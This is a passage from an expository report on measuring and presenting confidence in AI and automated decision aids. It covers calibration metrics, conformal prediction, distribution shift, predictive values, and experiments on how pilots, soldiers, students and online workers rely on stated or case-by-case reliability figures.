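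The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an output has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score at confidence $p$ is $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Overstating and understating confidence both worsen the expected score.

### A calibrated score that tells nobody anything

Calibration error lacks this protection. A model that attaches 0.7 to all 100 outputs, 70 of which are right, has a calibration error of zero but, like the aid that gave every image 88%, does not separate right outputs from wrong ones. Berta and colleagues note that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to discard what it computed and always report the average.

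The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures discrimination. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of right outputs that score above it against the share of wrong outputs that do. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and one no better than chance gives 0.5.

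In the example there are 70 right outputs and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right output has the higher score in 40 × 20 = 800 of them. Another 1,000 pairs are tied, and each tie counts as half, which adds 500. The area is 1,300 divided by 2,100, or 0.62. For the model that always gives 0.7, every pair is a tie, so the area is 0.5.

Correcting the example's scores means replacing 0.9 with 0.8, the model's actual accuracy at that score. The table also shows how many of the 30 errors an overseer with time to check 50 outputs would expect to find if she started with the lowest scores.

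| Score | Calibration error | Brier score | ROC area | Errors found in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 | 20 |
| 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 (corrected) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 20 |

The overconfident score is more useful to her than the perfectly calibrated constant one. The correction removes the calibration error but doesn't change the area under the ROC curve, because it keeps the outputs in the same order. Better discrimination requires a better model or more information about each case.

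The Brier score ranks the three sensibly, but the differences are small and the scale is hard to read. Statisticians explain the score by splitting it into three parts. The first depends only on how often the model is right (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here), so no confidence score can change it. The second is subtracted and measures how well the confidence score separates good outputs from bad ones (0.01 for the two-level score). The third is added and measures miscalibration (0.005 before the correction).

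Because of the fixed part, Brier scores from different tasks are not comparable. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Confidence Bench* that someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always reports 25% confidence gets 0.1875. That looks better than the example's 0.205, although the guesser is wrong three times in four.

Calibration error has a different weakness as a ranking tool. Berta and colleagues found that corrections which sort scores into bins and give every score in a bin the same value did well on calibration error but often made the Brier score worse. Merging the scores in a bin removes some of the differences between them, so a developer who reports only calibration error could look better by giving the overseer less information.

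### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Engineers fix the probability in advance, say 90%, and the method returns as many possible answers as it needs to reach it. On an easy image the analyst would see "truck", and on a hard one "truck or bus". Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a basic version that works like this with 500 labelled images that the model has not trained on:

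1. For each image, the engineers look up the share that the model gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. A high result means a bad miss.
2. They sort the 500 results from lowest to highest and take the 451st. (The position is 501 × 0.9, rounded up.) Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new image, the set includes every label with a share of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%.

If the model gives a new image 55% for truck, 35% for bus and 10% for car, the set is "truck or bus".

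The reason this works has nothing to do with the quality of the model. If the new image comes from the same source as the 500, its own miss is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the lowest 451 is 451/501, just over 90%, and whenever it does, the set contains the true label. The general guarantee for a chosen error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ labelled cases is

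$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{true label in set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

A bad model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its sets are less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the model's scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time.

The guarantee is an average over all images. Suppose 800 of the analyst's 1,000 images are clear and 200 are hazy, and the sets contain the true label for 760 of the clear images and 140 of the hazy ones. The sets then contain the true label for 900 of the 1,000 images, as promised, but miss it for 30% of the hazy ones. Angelopoulos and Bates say the basic method tends to fall short of its target on hard groups and exceed it on easy ones. They describe a variant, meant to reduce this problem, that adds labels from the most likely downwards until their combined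 share reaches a calibrated total.

The guarantee is also an average over the possible choices of the 500 images. If engineers calibrate a system once, on one set of 500, its long-run success rate will usually be between about 87% and 93%.

An analyst looking at one image would like to know that this set has a 90% chance of containing the true label. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that no method can guarantee this exactly for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), an earlier proof covers inputs that vary continuously, as most measurements do. Any method that kept such a promise for all possible data would have to return trivial sets, too wide to be of any use. Researchers have therefore worked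 on weaker promises. Engineers could, for example, run the whole procedure separately on hazy images, which would give the analyst 90% on average in haze, though still not for the image in front of her. (Other researchers have run trials to see whether people decide better when they see such sets.)

### When conditions change

A correction fitted on one kind of image may not suit another. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. Every method they tried became less well calibrated as the distortion grew. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the median calibration error over the 80 distorted versions was 0.127 for uncorrected scores. Temperature scaling, with $T$ chosen on undistorted images, reduced the median to 0.049, but the error was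 still at least 0.180 in the worst quarter of the versions.

An ensemble did better, with a median error of 0.037 and an error of at least 0.110 in the worst quarter. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. Ovadia and colleagues thought five networks might be enough, but running five takes about five times as much computation as running one. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its input data with random values. Its calibration was slightly worse with temperature scaling than with no correction (a median error of 0.113 against 0.097).

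These networks were small by current standards, but newer and larger ones still have the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial photographs. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use. About half of the 16 had been trained on satellite or aerial imagery, and on clean images that half had an average calibration error of 0.034. When simulated cloud was added at the middle of five levels of severity, their error rose to 0.400, and accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images left the error at 0.403.

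Almost every encoder erred in the same direction, towards overconfidence. The Air Force program described earlier fits the same pattern.

Even if all the scores are too high, they can help an overseer if the lowest ones mark the worst outputs. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether they do by setting aside the 10% of outputs with the lowest confidence, as a system would if it passed them to a person. On clean images, this raised the accuracy of the remaining outputs. The gain shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, because cloud had damaged discrimination as well as calibration. At that point, a person checking the set-aside outputs would have found no more errors than by choosing outputs at random.

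Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical method with a built-in uncertainty estimate, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Testing on clean images didn't help to choose an encoder, because the encoders' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud.

The clouds were artificial. The researchers also trained only the classifier on top of each encoder, so retraining the whole network might give better results. Blurring the images did much less damage than cloud. But an adversary could disrupt a targeting system more severely than simulated cloud does, and the correction most developers would try first did nothing even against the simulated cloud.

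Some changes in conditions are easier to handle. If the share of hazy images rises from a fifth to half, engineers can give the hazy images in their held-out set more weight and refit the correction. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this kind of reweighting can work if the relation between images and labels has stayed the same and the old data cover the new conditions. It wouldn't work for a dust storm if nobody had ever photographed vehicles in one. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for changed conditions in the network's internal numbers instead of its confidence, but nobody has shown yet that this would produce better-calibrated scores.

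### Which group the percentage describes

Even when conditions stay the same, a score can be right on average but wrong for the cases a particular overseer handles. Suppose the aid gives 200 labels a confidence of 80% and 160 of them are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Half of the images come from inland, where 95 of 100 labels are right, and half from the coast, where only 65 of 100 are. An analyst who works only on the coast sees 80% beside labels that are wrong 35% of the time, and an engineer could not detect the problem from the reliability diagram.

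*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) recommends reporting calibration condition by condition for this reason, though its evidence is limited and comes from a single dataset. In another example, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that language models were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones.

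The coastal analyst's score could be based on coastal images alone, but some of her images are also hazy, taken at dawn or from an ageing camera, and the aid's accuracy may differ for each of these groups. Narrower groups resemble her image more closely but contain fewer cases, down to a group that contains only that image. There may be only three hazy dawn images of the coast from the ageing camera, which is too few to estimate the aid's accuracy.

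A frequency describes a group of cases, but each case belongs to many groups, and the data don't determine which group is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and John Venn wrote about it in the nineteenth century. Two aids could give the same image scores of 80% and 65% and both be perfectly calibrated, because each had grouped it with different images. The percentage on the analyst's screen therefore depends partly on groupings that engineers chose or that the network learned in training.

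Multicalibration is a partial answer. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed it as a protection against discrimination in predictions such as whether someone will repay a loan, where a score could be accurate for the population as a whole but consistently wrong for a minority. Engineers list a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and require the scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in all of them at once. The paper proves that for any collection of sufficiently large groups, there is a model that meets this requirement and is only slightly more complicated than a description of the groups.

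One way to build such a model is to find a group and a confidence level where scores and results disagree by more than the tolerance, adjust the scores there, and search again. In the coastal example, replacing 80% with 95% for the inland images and 65% for the coastal ones lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.14. Every adjustment lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't go below zero, so the search has to end. The adjustment also improves discrimination here, because the coastal labels, which are more often wrong, now have lower scores than the inland ones.

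The result is still an average, but over smaller groups. It covers only groups that engineers thought to list, that can be identified in the data, and that contain enough labelled cases to measure. If nobody recorded which camera took each image, the ageing camera's images cannot be one of those groups. If the analyst knows that the camera was knocked last week, she has good reason to trust its images less than the score suggests, but she cannot tell from the score how much less.

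## What an overall reliability figure tells an operator

Many operators never see a score for each case. Instead, they get one number for the whole system before they start work, such as "95% accurate". The meaning of that number is fairly clear for the vehicle aid, which labels every image. But for a detector that either raises an alarm or stays silent, "95%" could mean several things. An operator who takes it to mean the wrong one can overestimate the chance that an alarm is real by a factor of nearly six.

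### One detector, several percentages

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport security officer with an aid that sounds an alarm when it recognises a threat in a bag. The alarm sounds for 95% of bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags that don't. About one bag in 100 contains a threat. When the alarm sounds, the officer wants to know how likely it is that the bag contains one.

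It is tempting to say 95%, but the answer is 16%. The easiest way to see this is to count 10,000 bags:

| | Threat | No threat | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Harmless bags set off the alarm only one time in 20, but there are 99 times as many of them, so they cause most of the alarms. Bayes' theorem gives the same result without the counting:

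$$P(\text{threat}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

People call all of the following figures "reliability" or "accuracy":

| Figure | What it measures | This detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | How often the aid is right, alarms and silences together | 9,500 of 10,000, or 95% |
| Hit rate | How often the alarm sounds when there is a threat | 95 of 100, or 95% |
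| Correct-rejection rate | How often the aid stays silent when there is no threat | 9,405 of 9,900, or 95% |
| Positive predictive value | How often there is a threat when the alarm sounds | 95 of 590, or 16% |
| Negative predictive value | How often there is no threat when the aid is silent | 9,405 of 9,410, or 99.95% |

The overall success rate is especially misleading when the thing to be detected is rare. A detector that never sounded an alarm would be correct for 99% of these bags, four percentage points higher than the real detector.

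The officer needs the predictive values because she can use them directly to decide whether to open a bag. About one in six bags that set off the alarm contains a threat, so opening them makes sense if missing a threat is at least six times as bad as doing a search, which it obviously is at an airport. If there is no alarm, she would have to open nearly 1,900 bags to find one threat, which might be worth doing for a bomb but not for a penknife.

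Du and colleagues instead say that, leaving aside the high cost of a missed threat, the officer needs to open only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. But she can't tell which 16 contain the threats. If she opened 16 at random, she would find two or three threats and miss the other 13 or so. Since every alarm looks the same to her, she should open all the bags that set it off or none, depending on the costs.

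A drawback of predictive values is that they change with the share of bags that contain a threat. If 30% of bags contained one instead of 1%, the same detector's alarms would be right 89% of the time. Hit and correct-rejection rates do not depend on that share, so a manufacturer can measure them once and list them in the detector's specifications. Medical diagnostic tests are described by the same two rates, called sensitivity and specificity. If an HIV test had 99% for both, and one in 1,000 of the people tested were infected, a positive result would be right about 9% of the time.

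Anyone who gives an operator predictive values has to know how common threats are where she works and update the values when that changes. The accuracy rules in the EU's AI Act do not themselves specify which metric a provider must use. Even if the figure is correct, an airport told only that its system is "95%" accurate would not know how likely an alarm is to indicate a real threat.

### The drone experiment

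Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of figure matters to people doing a job. They recruited 61 university students and excluded one from the analysis, whose tracking was far worse than everyone else's. In each ten-second trial, a student used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair, which stood in for keeping a swarm of drones level. The drones also sent back four photographs, and on some trials one photograph showed a person, who counted as the threat. The student could look at the tracking display or the photographs but not both, and switching between them took half a second.

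An automated detector called out "Danger" when it recognised a threat. The student could report the threat without checking or switch displays to look for it first. Good tracking earned up to ten points a trial and correct detection up to five, with fewer points for slow reports. Everyone did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one, and 15 of each 50 contained a threat. The weaker detector caught 13 of the 15 and gave 11 false alarms, so it was right 74% of the time. The stronger one caught 14 and gave four false alarms, so it was right 90% of the time.

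The researchers randomly assigned each student to learn one kind of figure. For the weaker detector, one group learned its overall reliability, 74%. Another learned that the detector was right 54% of the time when it gave an alert and 92% when it stayed silent. A third learned its hit rate, 87%, and its correct-rejection rate, 69%. Each student had to calculate the figure correctly from an example before starting, and it stayed on the screen throughout.

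The biggest difference was in what the students did when the detector was silent:

| Figure shown | Silence accepted unchecked, weaker detector | Silence accepted unchecked, stronger detector | Points per trial, weaker detector | Points per trial, stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall success rate | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

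When the weaker detector was silent, it was right 92% of the time, but students who knew only its overall reliability of 74% still checked more than half the time. Like the analyst's 88%, the 74% is an average. It understates how reliable the detector is when silent and overstates how reliable its alerts are.

The extra checking did not make anyone much better at finding threats. Detection accuracy was between 84% and 86% in all three groups with the weaker detector, and between 90% and 91% with the stronger one. Checking made tracking worse, because students could not hold the circle steady while looking at photographs. Students given hit and correct-rejection rates tracked worst and had the lowest total scores. Those given predictive values scored slightly higher than those given the overall figure, but the difference could have been due to chance. Predictive values led to better reliance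 than the overall figure, but the experiment doesn't establish that they led to better results.

The groups also didn't differ reliably in how much they said they trusted the detector, or in how often they reported a threat without looking. With the weaker detector, they reported a threat without looking on only 18% to 33% of alerts. Some students said that tracking was boring and that they preferred to look at the photographs, so people check a machine for reasons other than doubt.

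Du and colleagues take 92% as the ideal share of silent trials to accept, which repeats the mistake about the bags. A student who checked every silent trial would have found two threats in 26 and gained at most 0.4 points a trial on average. If checking lost the student more tracking points than that, as it probably did, the best policy was never to check. This doesn't change the ranking of the groups, because the students with predictive values were still closest to the best policy.

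The experiment is small, with 20 students in each group. The students did not know in advance how common threats were, which put the hit-rate group at a disadvantage, though operators often don't know this either. The experiment leaves open whether hit rates would work if operators knew how common threats were, or if they were given counts of cases, such as "95 of every 590 alarms", which earlier research suggests people find easier to reason with than percentages.

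### Combat identification

The military research on this question is mostly about aids that help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. In one design, a device on the rifle sends a signal to the person the soldier is aiming at, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. A "friend" reading is always correct. If the aid gets no answer, the reading is "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend the aid failed to recognise.

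The soldier needs to know the predictive value of "unknown", meaning the share of unidentified people who are hostile. Like the share of threats among the officer's alarms, it depends on who is in the area. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated such an aid and told half their participants how often "unknown" meant an enemy. According to Du and colleagues, who reviewed these studies, the information had a positive effect on trust and reliance.

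Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then compared showing the same figure as a pie chart or a random mesh, each either built into the rest of the display or set apart from it. The mesh and the built-in display each led people to rely on the aid more appropriately and tell targets apart better. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence project, describes what looks like the same experiment, so the two accounts probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. Bryant adds that people's trust in such systems is not necessarily well calibrated but does guide how they use them. If so, a display that makes the figure hard to overlook might help more than a briefing that a soldier only partly remembers.

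In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds using a rifle-mounted identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight to varying degrees. The aid's reliability had a large effect on how many friendly targets they shot at, but no detectable effect on how many threats they missed. This is a reason to tell soldiers how reliable their aid is, though it is not evidence that telling them would have changed what they did.

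An overall success rate can help too. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four drones whose software sorted targets into enemy and friendly. Participants who knew how often the software identified targets correctly used it more sensibly and performed better. An overall rate was less misleading here than it would be for an alarm, because the drones had to label every target, as the vehicle aid does with images.

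Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found no benefit from telling operators how reliable an automatic system was. Their participants did three tasks at once, one of which was watching gauges that the system was supposed to reset when they showed abnormal values. The researchers told them the system's hit rate, saying that it corrected "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of the faults. Neither trust nor performance seemed any better than in an earlier study whose participants had no such information. Comparing across two studies is a weak test, but the hit rate might not have helped because it doesn't show how often faults occur. If a system misses half the faults, an operator needs to check the gauges every few minutes when they fail every minute, but hardly at all when they fail once a day.

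Du and colleagues suggest that this is why the literature looks inconsistent, since studies that gave people an overall rate or predictive values tended to find benefits, while hit rates did not help. This is plausible, and their own experiment supports it. But the earlier studies also differ in many other ways, including their tasks and displays, so the kind of figure may not be the whole explanation.

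### When operators have seen the system fail

An operator who has worked with a system weighs any stated reliability figure against her own impression of how good the system is. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) had students look at 200 slides of military terrain and decide whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an aid. Some believed the aid was a person and others believed it was a machine. Afterwards the researchers told half of the students how many mistakes the aid had made. All the students rated the aid and chose whether to rely on it for ten trials picked at random from the 200. Those who knew the number of mistakes rated the aid more favourably, whether they thought it was a person or a machine.

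The students' impressions of the automated aid were worse than its record justified. Across three experiments with nearly 275 students in total, participants tended to rely on themselves. They also rejected the automated aid's help more often than a human's, even though they rated automated aids higher. The researchers' explanation was that people expect a machine to be almost perfect, so they notice and remember its mistakes. They called this under-reliance "disuse" and over-reliance "misuse".

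In studies by Dzindolet's group (2003), students began by trusting an automated aid, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, trust and reliance went back up, even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it, so the explanation did not calibrate the students' trust.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told members of the public how accurate a model had been in testing and then let them see how it did in practice. They measured trust by asking people about it and by counting how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on observed accuracy. This may also be why trust in the drone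 experiment did not depend on which figure people saw. Those students found out after every trial whether they had been right, and all three groups used the same two detectors.

An operator needs to see many cases before her own experience is a good reason to overrule the stated reliability figure. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and people had up to 100 trials in which to report a change. If it fell from 90% to 85%, a person would see about 15 errors in 100 trials instead of 10, and those numbers vary a good deal by chance. Even someone who counted every error and compared the total with the halfway point between 10 and 15 would misjudge which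 aid she had more than one time in five. To be wrong only one time in 20, she would need roughly 470 trials, and she would have to find out each time whether the aid was right.

People also do more than count errors when they estimate a system's reliability. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes whether estimates based on experience rise with the system's reliability from whether they match the true rate. The study varied how long people used the system and how noticeable its errors were, since a glaring mistake could lower an estimate more than a subtle one.

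In Short (2026), *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use*, 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another decided whether a school should close because of expected snow, with help from an automated forecast. Greater reliability raised both trust in the forecast and dependence on it, but people still made too little use of highly reliable automation, much as the students with the camouflaged soldiers had.

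Professional operators may respond even less. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. They used automation set at 70% reliability about as much as automation set at 90%. Their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it, contrary to Bryant's summary of the combat experiments. The kind of task did predict use, as did the workload when a prompt suggested switching the automation on.

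Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of reliability, 70% and 90%, may have seemed good enough to people with four things to do. Treating both as good enough could well have been right, since the more an aviator used the automation, the better he tended to score. But 17 people are too few to rule out a modest difference between the two levels, and five minutes is not long to learn how reliable the automation is. The report doesn't mention anyone telling the aviators either figure, so the study shows how they responded to reliability they had to discover for themselves, not whether a stated figure would have changed their behaviour.

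*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback on trust calibration alongside a more transparent aid. The transparency helped, but the feedback did not make people's use of the automation any more accurate, so correcting people's trust directly is not an easy alternative to giving them a reliability figure. A higher figure may also have drawbacks. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that reliability promotes trust but may also make people worse at monitoring an automated system.

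### Graded alarms

A detector doesn't have to give the same alarm every time. Some say "warning" when they are fairly sure of a threat and "caution" when they are less sure, which researchers call likelihood alarms. Suppose the weaker drone detector, whose 24 alerts included 13 real threats, had split them like this (the split is invented):

| Alert | Number | Real threats | Positive predictive value |
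|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Caution | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| All alerts | 24 | 13 | 54% |

When the detector gives only one kind of alert, each alert a student sees has a 54% chance of being real. If it instead issued warnings and less certain cautions, she could report every warning without looking and spend her time checking the cautions. This works only if the detector can tell real alerts from false ones to some degree. Otherwise, warnings and cautions will both be right 54% of the time, and the labels will mislead her.

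Studies of these alarms go back at least to Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988). Du and colleagues summarise them as finding that operators generally trust the higher grades more and depend on them more. Trusting the higher grades more is appropriate, but it doesn't show that operators know how much more often those grades are right. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that such aids mostly helped people divide their attention, which improved their performance on the other task they were doing. The drone experiment found the same with its ordinary alerts.

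Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues (2017) tested a display with more than two grades. Participants looked at simulated sonar returns and decided whether each contained a target, while rings on the display showed how likely a target was, given the return. The rings gave a predictive value, the kind of figure that did best in the drone experiment, but they did not seem to make people any better at telling targets from noise. This may be because the rings gave participants little information they couldn't get by looking at the return. In the drone experiment, by contrast, students could get by without looking at all, and they could tell from the figure when that was safe.

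## What happens when people see confidence case by case

A likelihood alarm sorts alerts into a few grades, whereas a confidence score can differ for every output and change while an operator is still working on the same problem. Researchers tested this kind of confidence display with professional pilots well before the current generation of AI, and their results remain some of the best evidence for it.

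### Pilots in icing

Ice on an aircraft's wing or tail can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall call for roughly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse by trying to recover. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a neural network-based aid that helped pilots detect and respond to icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

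The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals suggest that the display helped by giving pilots a reason to suspect the diagnosis when confidence was low on a particular approach. A pilot who knows only that the aid is usually right has a reason to persist with a failing recovery.

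Thirty pilots is a small sample, but they were professionals doing a simulated version of their own job, whereas most research on reliance uses novices. The comparison is also useful to an organisation choosing between an overall reliability figure and an updated display, because pilots with the updated display did better than those given the overall figure.

In an earlier trial of an icing aid, pilots who got wrong information from the aid did worse than pilots who had no aid. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing condition, and nine had a command display that told them what to do about it. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, the loss was greatest with commands and in unfamiliar kinds of icing. The researchers concluded that status displays may be the safer choice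 in high-risk work unless the aid is perfect. The evidence is modest, with only nine pilots in each group, but the reasoning is plausible, since a pilot who has to work out the response herself has one more chance to notice that something is wrong.

Updating the display may matter because people are slow to learn about changes from experience alone. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army's research laboratory, reviews evidence that trust can lag well behind a change in a system's reliability and that failures affect trust more than successes do. The paper suggests that accurate confidence measures could help soldiers keep up with such changes, if those measures exist and people can use them.

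### Online workers and a model of income

Most later experiments recruit members of the public online. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to guess whether people in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age and occupation, and gave the chance, out of ten, that someone with each attribute earned more than $50,000. The workers practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40. For each one they made a guess, saw the information their group received, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

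The researchers showed half of the workers how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and checked that these figures were well calibrated. They also chose equal numbers of profiles from each band of confidence between 50% and 100%, so the workers saw more low-confidence cases than a random sample would have included. The model was right on 75% of these profiles, and the workers on their own were right on 65%.

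Workers who weren't shown the model's confidence switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Workers who were shown it switched more often than the others when it was above 80%, about as often when it was between 60% and 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. Their reliance on the model therefore followed its reliability from case to case, as trust calibration requires. The same pattern appeared among workers who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer. This is a harder test because they couldn't judge whether the answer was plausible.

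Workers who saw the model's confidence figure guessed incomes no more accurately than those who didn't, apparently because the profiles the model often got wrong were hard for the workers too.

In a follow-up, nine new workers saw a bar chart instead of the confidence figure. Each bar showed how far one fact about the person pushed the model towards predicting a high or low income. The chart could in principle show that the model was uncertain, since short or evenly balanced bars mean that no single fact decides the prediction. But these workers, much like those who saw only the prediction, switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence, and they were no more accurate.

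Nine people are too few to show that explanations don't help people calibrate their trust. Comparing two groups of nine gives a good chance of detecting a difference in averages only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, roughly 15 times the average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis. The researchers also recruited the nine separately, after the first experiment, so the comparison was not properly randomised. The confidence result is more reliable because 36 workers saw the confidence figure and 36 did not. The follow-up does show that the charts produced nothing like the shift that the confidence figure produced in a group of the same size.

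Two newer studies point the same way, though neither is conclusive. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. The three groups were about equally confident in their own decisions and reported relying on the AI to a similar degree. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

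*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with, judging by its test statistics, about 27 people. They answered 37% of the questions correctly on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. The AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, which they knew, so they would probably have done far better by accepting every answer.

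### When the confidence is wrong

The scores in the income experiment were well calibrated, but many real systems have scores that are too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how such scores affect people's decisions by setting the AI's confidence themselves. Participants recruited online decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first choice, saw the AI's choice and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Each group had 42 people, who did ten practice tasks, answered questions about the AI and then did 30 more tasks without learning which answers were right.

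Most people did not notice that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. When it was underconfident, 12 of the 42 said so, and when it was overconfident, 11 of the 42 did. Most of the others thought its confidence was about right. Trust ratings were similar in all three groups, but behaviour differed. People adopted the calibrated AI's advice 57% of the time. They adopted the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time and accepted more of its wrong answers. They adopted the underconfident AI's advice only 40% of the time and rejected more of its correct answers.

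Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people. Before the practice tasks, participants learned whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each practice task they learned whether they had been right, and at the end of practice, how accurate the AI had been.

| AI's average confidence (accuracy always 70%) | Noticed the mismatch, no warning | Noticed the mismatch, after warning | Accuracy gained from advice, no warning | Accuracy gained from advice, after warning |
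|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | No mismatch | No mismatch | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

With the warning, about three quarters of people recognised the mismatch between the AI's confidence and its accuracy, but this did not help them make better decisions. People warned that the AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their trust in the accuracy of its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on the rating scale, although the accuracy had not changed. People warned that the AI was underconfident should have relied on it more, but they trusted its predictions less than people without a warning did and followed its advice about as rarely.

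Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a machine's confidence by social rules, so that overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. Another, simpler reason may be that the warning gave the direction of the error but not its size. Its example had a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy, twice the real gap, so anyone who took it literally would have corrected too much. A message such as "subtract ten points from every score" might have worked better, but a developer who knew enough to write it could subtract the ten points before displaying the score.

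A modest error in the scores did harm in this experiment. The gap of ten points is smaller than the 16.5 that Guo and colleagues measured in a large network before correction, and far smaller than the gap in the Air Force targeting test. Without feedback, most people had no way to notice it. Every group saw a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a miscalibrated score is worse than none.

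### How people read a percentage

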